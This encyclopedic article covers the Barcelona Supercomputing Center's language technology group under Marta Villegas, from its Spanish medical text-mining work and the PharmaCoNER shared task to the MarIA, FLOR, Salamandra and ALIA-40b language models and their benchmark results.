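# The Language Technologies Unit of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center: its history and leadership

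## What is the BSC's language technology group, and who is Marta Villegas?

The Language Technologies Unit is a research group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC). It builds software and collects data for Spanish, Catalan and Spain's other official languages, and publishes much of both for anyone to use. Its best-known products are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Marta Villegas, a specialist in language resources, led the group as it turned from medical text mining to these models, and was still its director in 2025. During 2026 BSC moved the language teams into a new AI Institute, and it is less clear who leads them now.

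The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) is Spain's national supercomputing centre. It is a public consortium owned by the Spanish state (60%), the Catalan government (30%) and the Polytechnic University of Catalonia (10%). It runs MareNostrum, one of the most powerful supercomputers in Europe, for outside researchers, and does its own research in computer science and in the life, earth and engineering sciences. It had over 1,000 staff from 60 countries, according to one of its job adverts from 2026. The Spanish and Catalan governments, its two main owners, gave the language group its mandate.

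### Some terms, and why a supercomputing centre works on language

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language, including translation, transcription and question answering. Text mining is the part of NLP that extracts structured facts from free text, for instance a table of drug names from hospital letters. Both depend on corpora, which are large collections of text or recorded speech that researchers have gathered and cleaned to train or test programs.

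A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words. In training, it gets a passage with some words hidden or the continuation cut off, and it assigns a probability to each word that might fill the gap. The training program compares this with the real text and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the right word becomes more probable next time. It does this over billions of words. People usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters.

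The group needs a supercomputer to train its largest model, ALIA-40b, which has about 40 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 80 gigabytes. According to *ALIA 40b*, the model's page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share such systems, each graphics processor in MareNostrum 5 has 64 gigabytes of memory. One processor therefore can't even store the model, and training takes several times more memory than storage because the program also has to store corrections for every parameter. The relevant part of MareNostrum 5 has 4,480 processors, four in each of its 1,120 nodes, and few universities have anything comparable.

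BSC's language researchers came from its Life Sciences department, where the Text Mining Unit worked mainly on medical texts. The language group stayed in that department long after most of its work was no longer medical.

### Research lines and mandate

Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Language Technologies Laboratory*, a description from April 2025, divides the work into five lines. The language modelling team builds the large models and applies them to particular tasks. Aitor Gonzalez-Agirre, who has a doctorate in NLP from the University of the Basque Country, led it in 2024, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Aitor Gonzalez Aguirre*. The speech team works on recognition (turning speech into text), synthesis (the reverse) and speaker detection. It handles every step from gathering recordings to deploying the finished model.

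The third line is machine translation. Its head in 2025 was Maite Melero, a computational linguist who had worked at Microsoft Research, according to CCCB's *Maite Melero*, a speaker's profile from a Barcelona cultural centre. Her team collects parallel data (the same text in two languages) and produces artificial examples where real ones are scarce. It also works on translating sign language into spoken language. The other two lines support the rest. A technology transfer team helps companies and public administrations adopt the results, and a team of engineers adapts the training process to BSC's machines.

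The group puts more effort into data than the list of teams suggests. Catalan lacked the thousands of hours of open, transcribed recordings that current speech recognition methods need. For *ParlamentParla* (2022), Baybars Kulebi, Carme Armentano-Oller, Carlos Rodriguez-Penagos and colleagues turned public recordings of the Catalan parliament into a corpus of more than 600 hours. The group also recruited volunteers to read sentences aloud for Common Voice, the Mozilla foundation's open collection of recorded speech. Catalan has relatively few speakers, but through this effort it had more recorded hours and more validated hours than any other language in the collection by version 16.1, as Armentano-Oller, Montserrat Marimon and Villegas reported in *Becoming a High-Resource Language in Speech* (2024).

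The Spanish and Catalan governments have given the group a mandate to develop open-source resources and infrastructure for the two languages. The group is also the technical office that coordinates these national projects. In that role it hosts two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that researchers use to compare models: EvalES for Spanish and CLUB for Catalan. The group therefore maintains tests that others use to judge its own models, but the tests are public, so anyone can rerun them.

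### Villegas's career

Villegas worked for about two decades on dictionaries, annotated texts and the formats for exchanging them before she turned to language models. The Org's *Marta Villegas*, a page on a website that compiles profiles, lists her at the University of Barcelona from 1992 to 2002, at Pompeu Fabra University as a senior researcher from 2007 to 2015, and at the Autonomous University of Barcelona from September 2015 to September 2016. At the Autonomous University, she managed a multimodal corpus, which combines text with other media. The profile gives February 2017 as the date she joined BSC and lists nothing for 2002 to 2007.

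An aggregator is weak evidence for exact dates. Her publications fit the dates but don't confirm them, because her author page in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, doesn't list employers. Her earliest papers there, from 2000 to 2002, are about computational lexicons, which are dictionaries written for programs. She took part in SIMPLE and ISLE, two international efforts to agree on a common structure for dictionary entries so that lexicons in different languages could work together. In 2012 she was helping to build the IULA Treebank, a planned collection of about 60,000 Spanish sentences with their grammatical structure marked. IULA is Pompeu Fabra's institute of applied linguistics, so this project matches the profile. Her first papers on Spanish medical text date from 2019, two years after her supposed start at BSC.

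One older experiment deals with a problem that the BSC group still has. In *Leveraging RDF Graphs for Crossing Multiple Bilingual Dictionaries* (2016), Villegas, Melero, Núria Bel and Jorge Gracia linked 22 bilingual dictionaries into a network that connects each word to its translations. When a chain of translations passes through several languages and returns to its starting word, the words in it probably share a meaning, so the program can propose translations that no dictionary contains. To test this, they removed the English–Spanish dictionary, generated a new one from the rest of the network and compared it with the original. They also generated an English–French dictionary, which the network had lacked.

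A later project with Villegas as principal investigator also aims to create missing data for one language from data for others. The shortage is much the same as in 2016, but the methods are entirely different. EuroHPC JU, the European body for shared supercomputing, lists the project as a proposal to have strong language models write training examples for Iberian languages. The team then checks the examples with bias and similarity filters and a second model used as a judge, and releases them under open licences.

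Melero and Marimon both wrote papers with Villegas well before they co-wrote the BSC group's papers about Catalan. Melero did so in 2014 and 2016, and Marimon in 2008 and 2012.

### From text mining leader to laboratory director

Villegas led text mining at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) in 2021 and 2022. The group was called the Language Technologies Unit by about 2023, when BSC advertised six positions in it. The date comes from the job codes, such as "1123lstmre1", which seem to combine a serial number, the year, the department, the group and the grade of the post. This code would then mean post 11 of 2023, in Life Sciences and in text mining. If so, the administration still filed the group under its old name when the new one was already in use.

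A Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) staff list that was online in December 2024 names Villegas as leader of the Language Technologies Unit. She had the same title when she spoke at a session on public AI in Paris on 11 February 2025, according to ENS-PSL's *Marta Villegas*. By April 2025 BSC's web page for the group was headed "Language Technologies Laboratory", and a 2025 BSC staff list names her as the laboratory's director. The name therefore changed from Unit to Laboratory between December 2024 and April 2025. The change seems to have meant little at first, since the text under the new heading still used "Unit" throughout and the group remained in Life Sciences.

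Before that change, Villegas won the 2022 City of Barcelona Prize for experimental sciences and technology for AINA and MarIA, the group's Catalan and Spanish projects. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Premio Ciudad de Barcelona para la investigadora Marta Villegas*, the jury considered the projects a decisive step in preserving the linguistic heritage of both languages on the internet, as well as an advance in language technology.

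### The case for public models

When she won, Villegas said that AINA and MarIA gave the group the means to secure the position of "our languages" in the digital world and in research. She also said that research in the field had just made a disruptive leap, allowing things that had been unthinkable. She was speaking in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

The papers she has co-written give the argument in more detail. *Building a Data Infrastructure for a Mid-Resource Language* (Gonzalez-Agirre, Marimon, Rodriguez-Penagos et al., 2024) argues that applications built on language models benefit their users, and that people without access to them are at a serious disadvantage. Because models need vast amounts of text, the gap between languages that have it and languages that don't is wider than ever, and AINA exists to close that gap for Catalan. The paper acknowledges the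 "sometimes disheartening truth" of working with languages that have little data.

That argument works better for Catalan than for Spanish, which has hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of text online. For Spanish, the case depends more on who controls the models and on what terms others may use them. BSC presents ALIA, the national programme behind its largest model, in this way. Its release *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure*, published by Science|Business, describes the programme as strengthening the "technological sovereignty of Spain and Europe". Even if the programme does this, a public model may not be as good as a commercial one. A ministry or a hospital might still prefer a somewhat weaker model that it can inspect and run on its own machines.

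The group has been fairly cautious in its papers about what such models can match. In *FLOR* (2024), Severino Da Dalt, Joan Llop, Irene Baucells and colleagues assumed that the means to train large models from scratch are lacking for languages with less data. They adapted the vocabulary of BLOOM, an existing open multilingual model, and continued training it on 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The resulting model was consistently better on Catalan and Spanish tasks. The group has since trained its Salamandra models from scratch, so the constraint was partly a lack of means at the time.

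In *Multi-LMentry* (2025), Luca Moroni, Javier Aula-Blasco, Simone Conia and colleagues tested models on very simple tasks in nine languages, including Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. People with only elementary Basque scored almost perfectly on the Basque version, but the best open multilingual models of the time fell short of human performance in many languages. Models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are out of date, but the test exposed failures that tests in a single language would miss.

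In *Marta Villegas*, her BSC biography, Villegas also commits herself to passing the group's results on to industry and society. One applied project dealt with an information chatbot to which people disclosed details about themselves and where they lived during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Extending Off-the-shelf NER Systems to Personal Information Detection* (Mario Mina, Carlos Rodríguez, Gonzalez-Agirre and Villegas, 2024) describes the system they built to find and mask those details before anyone stored the conversations. Their system caught 99% of the personal data, but its precision was only 0.64, so about a third of what it flagged was not personal data. For privacy, flagging too much is better than missing personal data. The main difficulty was that the researchers could not look at the conversations, for the same privacy reasons that made the system necessary.

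### The AI Institute and the present leadership

BSC created its AI Institute in 2025. In May of that year, Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Researcher Ricardo Baeza-Yates to lead the new BSC AI Institute* (2025) announced the first director's appointment. Three months later, BSC and Baeza-Yates agreed to end the appointment on 31 August because of "unfulfilled mutual expectations", according to a statement carried in AIwire's *BSC to Begin Search for New AI Institute Director* (2025). By September 2026 the director was Diego Perino, according to Europa Press' *No estamos cerca de una catástrofe por la IA* (2026).

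The language teams joined the Institute after it was founded. In January 2026, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's advert for a speech post, *Research engineer*, still placed the job in the Language Technologies Laboratory. By the middle of the year, BSC was recruiting for the same kind of work under the Institute's name, through *Research Engineer* for the speech team and *Research engineer for language technologies* for the language modelling team. Both later adverts placed the jobs in the Directors Department, so the group's long stay in Life Sciences probably ended in the first half of 2026, although the language modelling team still listed biomedical text mining among its subjects.

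BSC also advertised for a senior researcher to lead the machine translation team from 16 July 2026 and for someone to lead the language modelling team from 15 September. Melero had led the first team and Gonzalez-Agirre the second. The advertisements don't necessarily mean that either had left, since public bodies also hold open competitions to make a current employee's post permanent.

Villegas's position is less clear. BSC's 2026 job adverts describe the teams she used to direct but don't name her, or anyone else, as head of language technologies. She may still hold that role inside the Institute, or the role may no longer exist and the team leaders may now answer directly to Perino.

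## What did the Text Mining Unit do with medical texts?

The Text Mining Unit built programs that find mentions of drugs, diseases and other information in Spanish medical texts, and published annotated texts so that others could build such programs too. The work started at the Spanish National Cancer Research Centre (CNIO) in Madrid and moved to BSC in stages between 2017 and 2019. By 2021 the unit was training language models on medical text. The group split in two some time between February 2022 and September 2024, and Martin Krallinger, who had headed the unit at CNIO, kept the biomedical work.

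### From CNIO to BSC

At CNIO, Krallinger's group was the Biological Text Mining Unit, and much of its work was on chemistry. It released annotated texts and ran competitions for programs that find chemical names. In 2017 it published a long review of text mining for chemistry, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Spanish researchers review the state-of-the-art text mining technologies for chemistry*. The review's senior researcher was Alfonso Valencia, who had just left CNIO to direct the Life Sciences department at BSC.

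Plan TL, the Spanish government's 2015 plan to promote language technology in Spanish and the co-official languages, funded the work on Spanish medical text. In 2016 the Secretariat of State for Telecommunications commissioned CNIO to develop and apply text extraction for biomedicine, according to the centre's accounts in Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 21 de julio de 2017* (2017). The next year's accounts, in Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 23 de julio de 2018* (2018), still list the commission among CNIO's activities but also record Valencia's departure.

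A technical office ran the health part of the plan. In an April talk, *Minería de textos en Biomedicina*, Valencia (2017) described its tasks as annotating Spanish scientific abstracts, keeping a register of existing programs, testing programs automatically, and connecting all of this to BSC's computers. BSC was therefore involved in the work within months of Valencia's move. Krallinger presented the office's results in 2018 as head of a unit at CNIO, but with a BSC e-mail address.

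The formal transfer of the contract came after the people and the computing had moved. In *Synergies between the Spanish Plan-TL & ELG*, Villegas (2020) dated CNIO's commission to 2016–2019 and BSC's management of the health work to 2019–2022.

### Why Spanish clinical text needed its own tools

In *Actuaciones de la Oficina Técnica de Sanidad* (2018), Krallinger estimated that about 80% of health data is "locked" in unstructured form, mostly free text but also images and video. Doctors in Galicia, a region of 2.7 million people, write 200,000 clinical notes a day. A hospital can search a table of laboratory results in seconds, but somebody has to read the notes to find out from them which patients reacted badly to a drug.

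Doctors' notes are also harder to process than ordinary Spanish. Krallinger and Miranda (2019) listed the difficulties in *Terminologías, ontologías, integración e interoperabilidad de recursos en Sanidad*: a telegraphic style, clipped words such as "derma" for *dermatología*, unstandardized abbreviations, and borrowed English terms that leave several names for one thing. Most research on clinical text used English, so few existing programs could handle any of these difficulties.

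Hospitals and health agencies wanted practical tools. In *Estado actual y tendencias de las Tecnologías del lenguaje en Sanidad*, a talk from the research centre Vicomtech, del Pozo named automatic coding of diagnoses, programs to turn free text into structured records, and help with anonymisation. The technical office's longer list of applications included spotting side effects in notes from family doctors and paediatricians, extracting data from stroke patients' discharge reports, and sorting patients' complaints by subject.

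Privacy was the main obstacle, because programs learn from examples and the best examples are real patients' records. The office adapted American rules on what counts as identifying information to Spain, and looked at substitutes such as synthetic cases, the records of people who had died, and word statistics derived from real notes. In 2020, BSC signed an agreement with Barcelona's Hospital Clínic to work together on the COVID-19 emergency, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2020). The two planned a model that would use clinical reports to predict how a patient's illness would develop, a project that ESMARTCITY (2020) described as part of Plan TL.

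The unit relied on shared tasks rather than writing all the programs itself. In these competitions, the organisers publish annotated texts, other teams use them to build programs, and the organisers score the programs on texts whose answers they have kept back. In one task, MESINESP, teams labelled medical articles by subject. *Iniciativas de evaluación para la indización semántica de literatura médica en español*, by Krallinger, Intxaurrondo and colleagues, explains that teams had to label new articles before the human indexers reached them, and that the indexers' labels then became the answers. Plan TL paid prizes of €1,000 and €500. Another task, MEDDOPROF, dealt with patients' occupations.

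### PharmaCoNER, step by step

PharmaCoNER, held in 2019, was the first shared task on finding drugs and chemicals in Spanish medical texts. Krallinger and Villegas were among the organisers. *PharmaCoNER* (Gonzalez-Agirre, Marimon and colleagues, 2019) describes how the task worked.

The organisers began with 1,000 clinical cases, about 397,000 words in total, from Spanish medical journals whose content anyone may reuse. Each case describes one patient, much as a hospital record does. The organisers then translated the annotation rules from earlier English-language chemistry tasks and revised them with doctors and medicinal chemists, checking after each round whether annotators agreed. In the final check, two experts independently marked the same 50 cases. They agreed on 93% of the mentions, but on only 76% when they also had to choose the same code for the substance.

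The finished corpus had 7,624 mentions. Of these, 4,398 were chemicals with a code in a standard terminology, usually SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of medical concepts. Another 3,009 were proteins and genes, and 50 were chemicals without a code. The remaining 167 were general substances such as alcohol and tobacco, which did not count towards the score.

Teams received 500 cases for training and 250 for adjusting their programs. The organisers hid the last 250, the test cases, among 3,751 documents so that nobody could correct the output by hand. In the first part of the task, a program had to give the position and type of every mention. In the second, it had to list the SNOMED CT codes for the substances in each case.

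The score was the F-score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of a program's answers that are right and recall (R) is the share of the real mentions that it finds. It is high only if both precision and recall are high.

Twenty-two teams entered the first part. The winning program, from Harbin Institute of Technology in China, had a precision of 0.912, a recall of 0.909 and an F-score of 0.911. The test contained 1,842 scored mentions, so the program proposed about 1,835, of which about 1,674 were right, and missed about 168. Only seven teams entered the second part. Two people from Spain with no listed institution won it with 0.916, more than six points ahead of the University of the Basque Country.

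Among the organisers' own entries, a program that looked only for names it had seen in the training texts scored 0.638. The unit's neural program, PharmaCoNER Tagger, scored 0.821 with word embeddings from general Spanish and 0.853 with embeddings from medical Spanish. (Word embeddings are lists of numbers, one per word, that place words with similar uses close together.) The unit had made the medical embeddings itself from Wikipedia and the journals in SciELO, an open-access library. Using medical text had therefore raised the score by about 0.03, which was a good reason to gather more of it.

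The winning score was close to the experts' 93% agreement, although the two figures measure slightly different things. The score probably overstates how well the programs would have done in a hospital, because journal authors write for readers they don't know, and the organisers noted that case reports mention a narrower range of chemicals than research papers or patents. Abbreviations of one or two letters remained difficult, and hospital notes contain many abbreviations.

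### The biomedical language models

At a meeting about health in December 2019, a month after the PharmaCoNER workshop, Villegas, Armengol and Asensio proposed that the unit replace word embeddings with models like BERT, which Google had released the year before (*Componentes e infraestructuras de tecnologías del lenguaje para sanidad*, 2019). A word embedding represents a word with the same numbers in every sentence. BERT also uses the surrounding words, so it can distinguish *alta* meaning "high" from *alta* meaning "discharge from hospital". The speakers wanted such models for biomedical Spanish, general Spanish and the co-official languages. The unit later became known mostly for this work.

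The first medical models, trained on 968 million words, appeared in September 2021 in *Biomedical and Clinical Language Models for Spanish* (Carrino, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2021). *Pre-trained Biomedical Language Models for Clinical NLP in Spanish* (Carrino, Llop and colleagues, 2022) used a larger corpus of 1.1 billion tokens. About four fifths of it came from a crawl of Spanish health websites, and the rest from clinical cases, journals, patents, Wikipedia and documents of the European Medicines Agency. The team also had 95 million tokens from more than 514,000 hospital documents, including discharge reports and X-ray reports.

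They trained two models from scratch, one on the biomedical corpus alone (bsc-bio-es) and one with the hospital documents added (bsc-bio-ehr-es). Training took 48 hours on 16 graphics processors. They then compared the two with six other models on three tests of finding terms in text. One was PharmaCoNER. Another, CANTEMIST, involves finding descriptions of tumours in 1,301 cancer case reports. The third, ICTUSnet, uses 1,006 real discharge reports of stroke patients from 18 Spanish hospitals.

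The table gives each model's average F-score over several training settings.

| Model | How it was made | PharmaCoNER | CANTEMIST | ICTUSnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bsc-bio-ehr-es | From scratch, biomedical and hospital text | 0.891 | 0.834 | 0.876 |
| bsc-bio-es | From scratch, biomedical text | 0.891 | 0.822 | 0.873 |
| XLM-R-Galén | Multilingual model, further trained on clinical cases | 0.875 | 0.808 | 0.872 |
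| mBERT-Galén | Multilingual model, further trained on clinical cases | 0.859 | 0.817 | 0.851 |
| BETO-Galén | Spanish model, further trained on clinical cases | 0.854 | 0.815 | 0.850 |
| mBERT | General multilingual model | 0.867 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| BioBERT | English biomedical model | 0.855 | 0.807 | 0.852 |
| roberta-base-bne | BSC's general Spanish model | 0.847 | 0.788 | 0.868 |

The unit's models had the best average on all three tests, though their lead over XLM-R-Galén on the stroke reports was tiny. With each model at its best setting, XLM-R-Galén was slightly ahead on those reports. BSC's general Spanish model came last on two of the tests, so a good model of everyday Spanish could not replace a medical one.

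Carrino and colleagues concluded from these results that training from scratch works better than continued training when there is enough data. Vocabulary may be part of the reason. Language models split rare words into pieces, and the 2021 paper had shown that a model that learned its pieces from general text splits medical terms into more pieces. In that paper, a model whose vocabulary came only from hospital documents did best on the stroke reports.

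The comparison could not establish which method was better, because the amount of training text could explain much of the gap. The three Galén models had continued their training on about 64 million tokens, while the unit's models were trained on more than 1.1 billion. For mBERT, the extra training lowered the score on two of the three tests. The researchers accepted that the question was open and planned to train their own models by the other method.

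None of the models reached 0.911, the winning score at PharmaCoNER in 2019. The researchers used a very simple final layer and short training for each test because they wanted to compare the models rather than to win.

Through this work, a group that had annotated texts and organised competitions became able to collect a billion words, clean them and train a model on BSC's machines. Eight of the nine people who wrote the 2022 paper also co-wrote that year's paper on MarIA, the group's general Spanish models. The unit was already looking beyond medicine in the autumn of 2020, when it advertised for a linguist to build Catalan resources in Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Computational linguist at the Text Mining unit*, although its mission statement still limited its work to biomedicine.

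### Two leaders, then two groups

It is unclear who led the unit in its last years. In August 2020, Krallinger signed a job notice as head of the Biological Text Mining Unit at BSC, the name his unit had used at CNIO (Krallinger, 2020). In February 2022, he used the same title to recruit for "my group", which the advert identified as the Text Mining Unit (Krallinger, 2022). But Villegas led text mining at BSC in 2021 and 2022, and Scientific Computing World called her "BSC text mining group manager" in its report on MarIA.

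Most likely, the unit had two senior researchers with separate lines of work. At the December 2019 meeting, Krallinger spoke about medical terminologies and Villegas about software and computing. Krallinger helped write the 2021 description of the health web crawl but was not an author of either paper on the biomedical models. Villegas was the last author of both, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. This is an inference from titles and author lists, and the two may have divided the unit's work differently in practice.

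The new name first appears with a date in September 2024, when Krallinger (2024), in *Health NLP*, was listed as head of Natural Language Processing for Biomedical Information Analysis (NLP4BIA). The split therefore happened between his February 2022 advert and that talk. 2022 or 2023 is more likely, because Villegas's side was already called the Language Technologies Unit by about 2023, but the renaming and the split may have been separate steps. BSC's page on the new group gives no founding date.

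BSC later listed Villegas's unit and Krallinger's group, NLP4BIA, separately in the Life Sciences department. The shared tasks moved to Krallinger's group. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *NLP for Biomedical Information Analysis* includes PharmaCoNER and MEDDOPROF among NLP4BIA's work, although Gonzalez-Agirre, the first author of the PharmaCoNER paper, stayed with Villegas. NLP4BIA also kept using the old unit's code repository. Its newer projects cover heart disease, rare diseases and occupational health, in Spanish, English and Catalan. Villegas's unit continued to do some medical work, as one of its job adverts shows.

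## How did the group come to build large language models?

The group came to large language models through a government commission to turn the National Library's archive of Spanish websites into a language model. BSC had first given the work to other departments. By July 2021 Villegas was managing the project, and her group had published the first results as MarIA. The group then built corpora and models for Catalan, and later trained the Salamandra family of multilingual models from scratch, whose largest model became ALIA-40b. These models did well in Catalan and Basque for their size when they appeared, but by September 2026 a Catalan language association was recommending models from Alibaba and Google for small computers.

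### The National Library's web archive

Spain's National Library archives Spanish websites under the legal deposit law. It copies every .es site once a year and makes smaller collections on chosen subjects, on major events and of sites that may soon disappear. SEAD, then the state secretariat for digital policy, commissioned BSC under Plan TL to move the archive's text to MareNostrum and build a model of Spanish and Spain's other languages from it. BSC had already stored 45 terabytes when it announced the project in *MareNostrum generará un modelo del lenguaje en español*.

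The announcement is undated, but BSC most likely published it in the first seven months of 2020. It mentions an anniversary in December 2019 as past, and a post on Narrativa's company blog, *Artificial Intelligence learns Spanish* (2020), described the project on 4 August 2020.

The two people it named as responsible were Quim Moré, a researcher in the department for computer applications in science and engineering, and David Vicente, who led a team in Operations. Neither was a text miner. Moré said BSC had a chance to match the large AI centres because it had both the computing power and a huge amount of good text.

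On 28 July 2021, Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Applications developers to have an artificial intelligence system* (2021) described Villegas as project manager and leader of the text mining group. The paper on the models lists ten authors, and neither Moré nor Vicente is among them. BSC did not explain in either announcement how the work passed to Villegas's group. Part of the reason may be that the work began with moving and storing the archive, which suited Operations, and then turned to building a model of the kind the text mining group had proposed for general Spanish in December 2019.

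### How MarIA's text was cleaned

The library did the first step on its own computers, extracting the text from web pages it had collected between 2009 and 2019. This produced 59 terabytes of files containing paragraphs, headings, link texts and some information about each page. *MarIA* (Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2021) describes the seven steps that followed.

Their program read the files, keeping track of where each document began and ended, and then repaired badly encoded characters. Next it dropped documents that were too short, contained too much program code or were not in Spanish. It split the remaining documents into sentences and removed the bad ones using two language detectors. The first was fast and set leniently to lose little Spanish, and the second, which was slower and more accurate, checked the sentences that had passed. The program then removed documents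 that shared too many five-word sequences with others and saved the result as plain text.

Removing duplicates cut the remaining data from about 2 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, roughly 1% of what the library had supplied. Duplicates were probably so common because a yearly crawl copies many unchanged pages again. The final corpus had 201 million documents and 135 billion words.

Sources differ on how much computing the cleaning took. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center reported 6.91 million processor hours. Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues reported 96 hours on 100 machines with 48 processor cores each, or about 461,000 core-hours. The larger figure may include time spent removing duplicates, or test runs and repeats.

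### What the first models could do

The group trained two models on this corpus, one with 125 million parameters and one with 355 million. Both used RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and learned by predicting hidden words in a single pass through the corpus. Training took 184,000 processor hours and more than 18,000 hours on graphics processors.

The researchers then compared the two with four other models on nine tests. The table shows results from five of the tests, including scores for BETO (an earlier Spanish model) and mBERT (Google's multilingual model). A perfect score is 1.

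| Test | MarIA base (125M) | MarIA large (355M) | BETO (110M) | mBERT (178M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in a text | 0.792 | 0.820 | 0.792 | 0.756 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.813 | 0.788 |
| Finding names in news articles | 0.896 | 0.905 | 0.877 | 0.881 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 0.853 | 0.841 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Sorting news by subject | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.962 |

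One of the MarIA models had the best score on eight of the nine tests, and BETO narrowly won the other. Size explains part of this, since the large MarIA model has more than three times as many parameters as BETO. The base model, which is close to BETO in size, beat it on six tests, tied on one and lost on two. The library's archive therefore helped, but by less than the eight top scores suggest.

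Another explanation for the pattern, from Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues, was that the other models' training data might have included some of the test material. Those models had trained on Wikipedia or on web text that may contain it, while MarIA's corpus did not include Wikipedia. The researchers said that the three tests on which MarIA had its largest lead did not come from Wikipedia, but one of them, the question-answering test, took some of its texts from Spanish Wikipedia. The group had written this test's 18,817 questions itself because the existing Spanish question-answering tests were mostly translations.

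In November 2021 the group added two models that generate text, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) announced in *First massive Artificial Intelligence system in the Spanish language, MarIA* (2021). The models had 117 million and 774 million parameters and used the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which learns to predict the next word. BSC said they could summarise documents and write a text from a headline. The researchers found no suitable Spanish tests for the models and reported only that the models' prediction errors fell smoothly during training, so there was little evidence of how well the models wrote.

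MarIA won the innovation prize at the first Archiletras awards, which honor work on the Spanish language. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center announced the prize in *El proyecto MarIA del BSC, premio Archiletras de la Lengua*, probably in July 2022.

### AINA: the same methods with less text

For MarIA, the group had enough text to discard 99% of it. Catalan has far less text online, so AINA, the Catalan government's language technology programme, needed a cleaning method that discarded less. Jorge Palomar-Giner, Jose Javier Saiz, Ferran Espuña and colleagues described one in *A CURATEd CATalog* (2024). Their program, CURATE, gives each document a quality score, whereas most cleaning programs apply a series of yes-or-no filters. Researchers can then choose a cut-off to suit the amount of text they have. To check the scores, the team asked people to compare documents, and the scores correlated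 significantly with their judgements.

The resulting corpus, CATalog, was the largest collection of Catalan text at the time and covers the Central, Valencian and Balearic varieties. The group later used CURATE for Salamandra too. For most of the curated collections, it kept only documents scoring above 0.8, but for its specialist Spanish texts on medicine, science and law, it accepted anything above 0.2.

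AINA also turned a public archive into training data, as MarIA had. The corpus of Catalan parliamentary speech was used to train speech recognition systems and trial versions of synthetic voices. For written Catalan, the group adapted BLOOM to create FLOR.

The translation team later built on the group's own general models. *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA* (2025) describes the translation models that BSC entered in that year's general task at WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The models came in versions with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the team compared them with specialised systems such as Google's MADLAD-400.

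### Salamandra

MareNostrum 5 gave the group enough computing power to train large models from scratch. Some Salamandra models were public by November 2024, according to the dates in Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra*. Aitor Gonzalez-Agirre, Marc Pàmies, Joan Llop and colleagues described the whole family in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). The models come in three sizes, with about 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters, and the smallest runs on ordinary computers.

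The training text covers 35 European languages and computer code. The team included Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque documents twice and halved the amount of code. Even so, English made up 42% of the words and Spanish 17%, compared with 1.7% for Catalan, 0.3% for Galician and 0.2% for Basque. Occitan, also an official language of Catalonia, made up 0.003%.

The team partly corrected for this imbalance when it built the model's vocabulary. A model that learns its word pieces mostly from English splits Basque words into many pieces, which makes Basque slower and more expensive to process. The team therefore derived its 256,000 pieces from equal amounts of text in every language, about 93 million words each. Basque words then needed far fewer pieces, and English and Spanish words only slightly more. Galician words also needed more, because they had benefited from the large amount of Portuguese,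 a closely related language, in the original mix.

Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 49 days on up to 512 graphics processors, or about 600,000 processor-hours. The first MarIA models had needed less than a thirtieth of that, even though they ran on much slower processors. The team started before MareNostrum 5 had opened to other users, when faulty processors and maintenance often interrupted the work. Later it had to queue with other users, and the 40-billion-parameter model ran on 512 to 2,048 processors depending on demand.

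The table shows how often each model picked the right ending for a short story. Each story has two possible endings, so guessing gives about 50%. Llama and Gemma are open models from Meta and Google. The 40-billion-parameter model was still in training when the report came out, so the last column gives the finished model's scores from Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b Model Card*. The card has no Galician score for this test.

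| Language | FLOR 6.3B | Salamandra 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | ALIA-40b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.6 | 79.1 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 83.2 |
| Spanish | 69.8 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 76.9 | 79.5 |
| Catalan | 70.9 | 75.5 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| Galician | 60.7 | 74.1 | 67.8 | 71.5 | – |
| Basque | 53.1 | 66.1 | 56.9 | 62.4 | 72.2 |

Salamandra 7B scored lower than Gemma in English and Spanish, about the same in Catalan and higher in Galician and Basque, although Gemma is somewhat larger. The group's extra attention to Spain's smaller languages therefore helped on this test. But Salamandra 7B solved only 6% of a set of maths word problems in Spanish, while Gemma solved 27%. Even the unfinished 40-billion-parameter model solved only 12%.

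These scores are for base models, which only continue a text. To make the two smaller models answer questions, the team trained them further on about 273,000 examples of requests and replies, two thirds of them in English. The researchers described the collection as mainly the work of people, but by their own count other models had generated slightly more than half of it. This training improved the models on nearly half of the tests but made their translations worse, a decline the researchers called "particularly worrying". Among the tuned models of about this size, Gemma and Mistral, a French model, led on most tasks.

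### ALIA-40b, and from base model to assistant

Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced the ALIA programme in January 2025. BSC presented ALIA-40b as "the most advanced public multilingual foundational model in Europe" in *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (2025). ALIA-40b is Salamandra's 40-billion-parameter model under another name. According to the technical report of February 2025, it was still being trained, so the government launched the programme before its main model was finished.

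The finished model had trained on 9.37 trillion tokens. Near the end of training, the team used 160 billion tokens of its best text. It then used another 6.3 billion to increase how much text the model can handle at once, from about 4,000 tokens to about 32,000.

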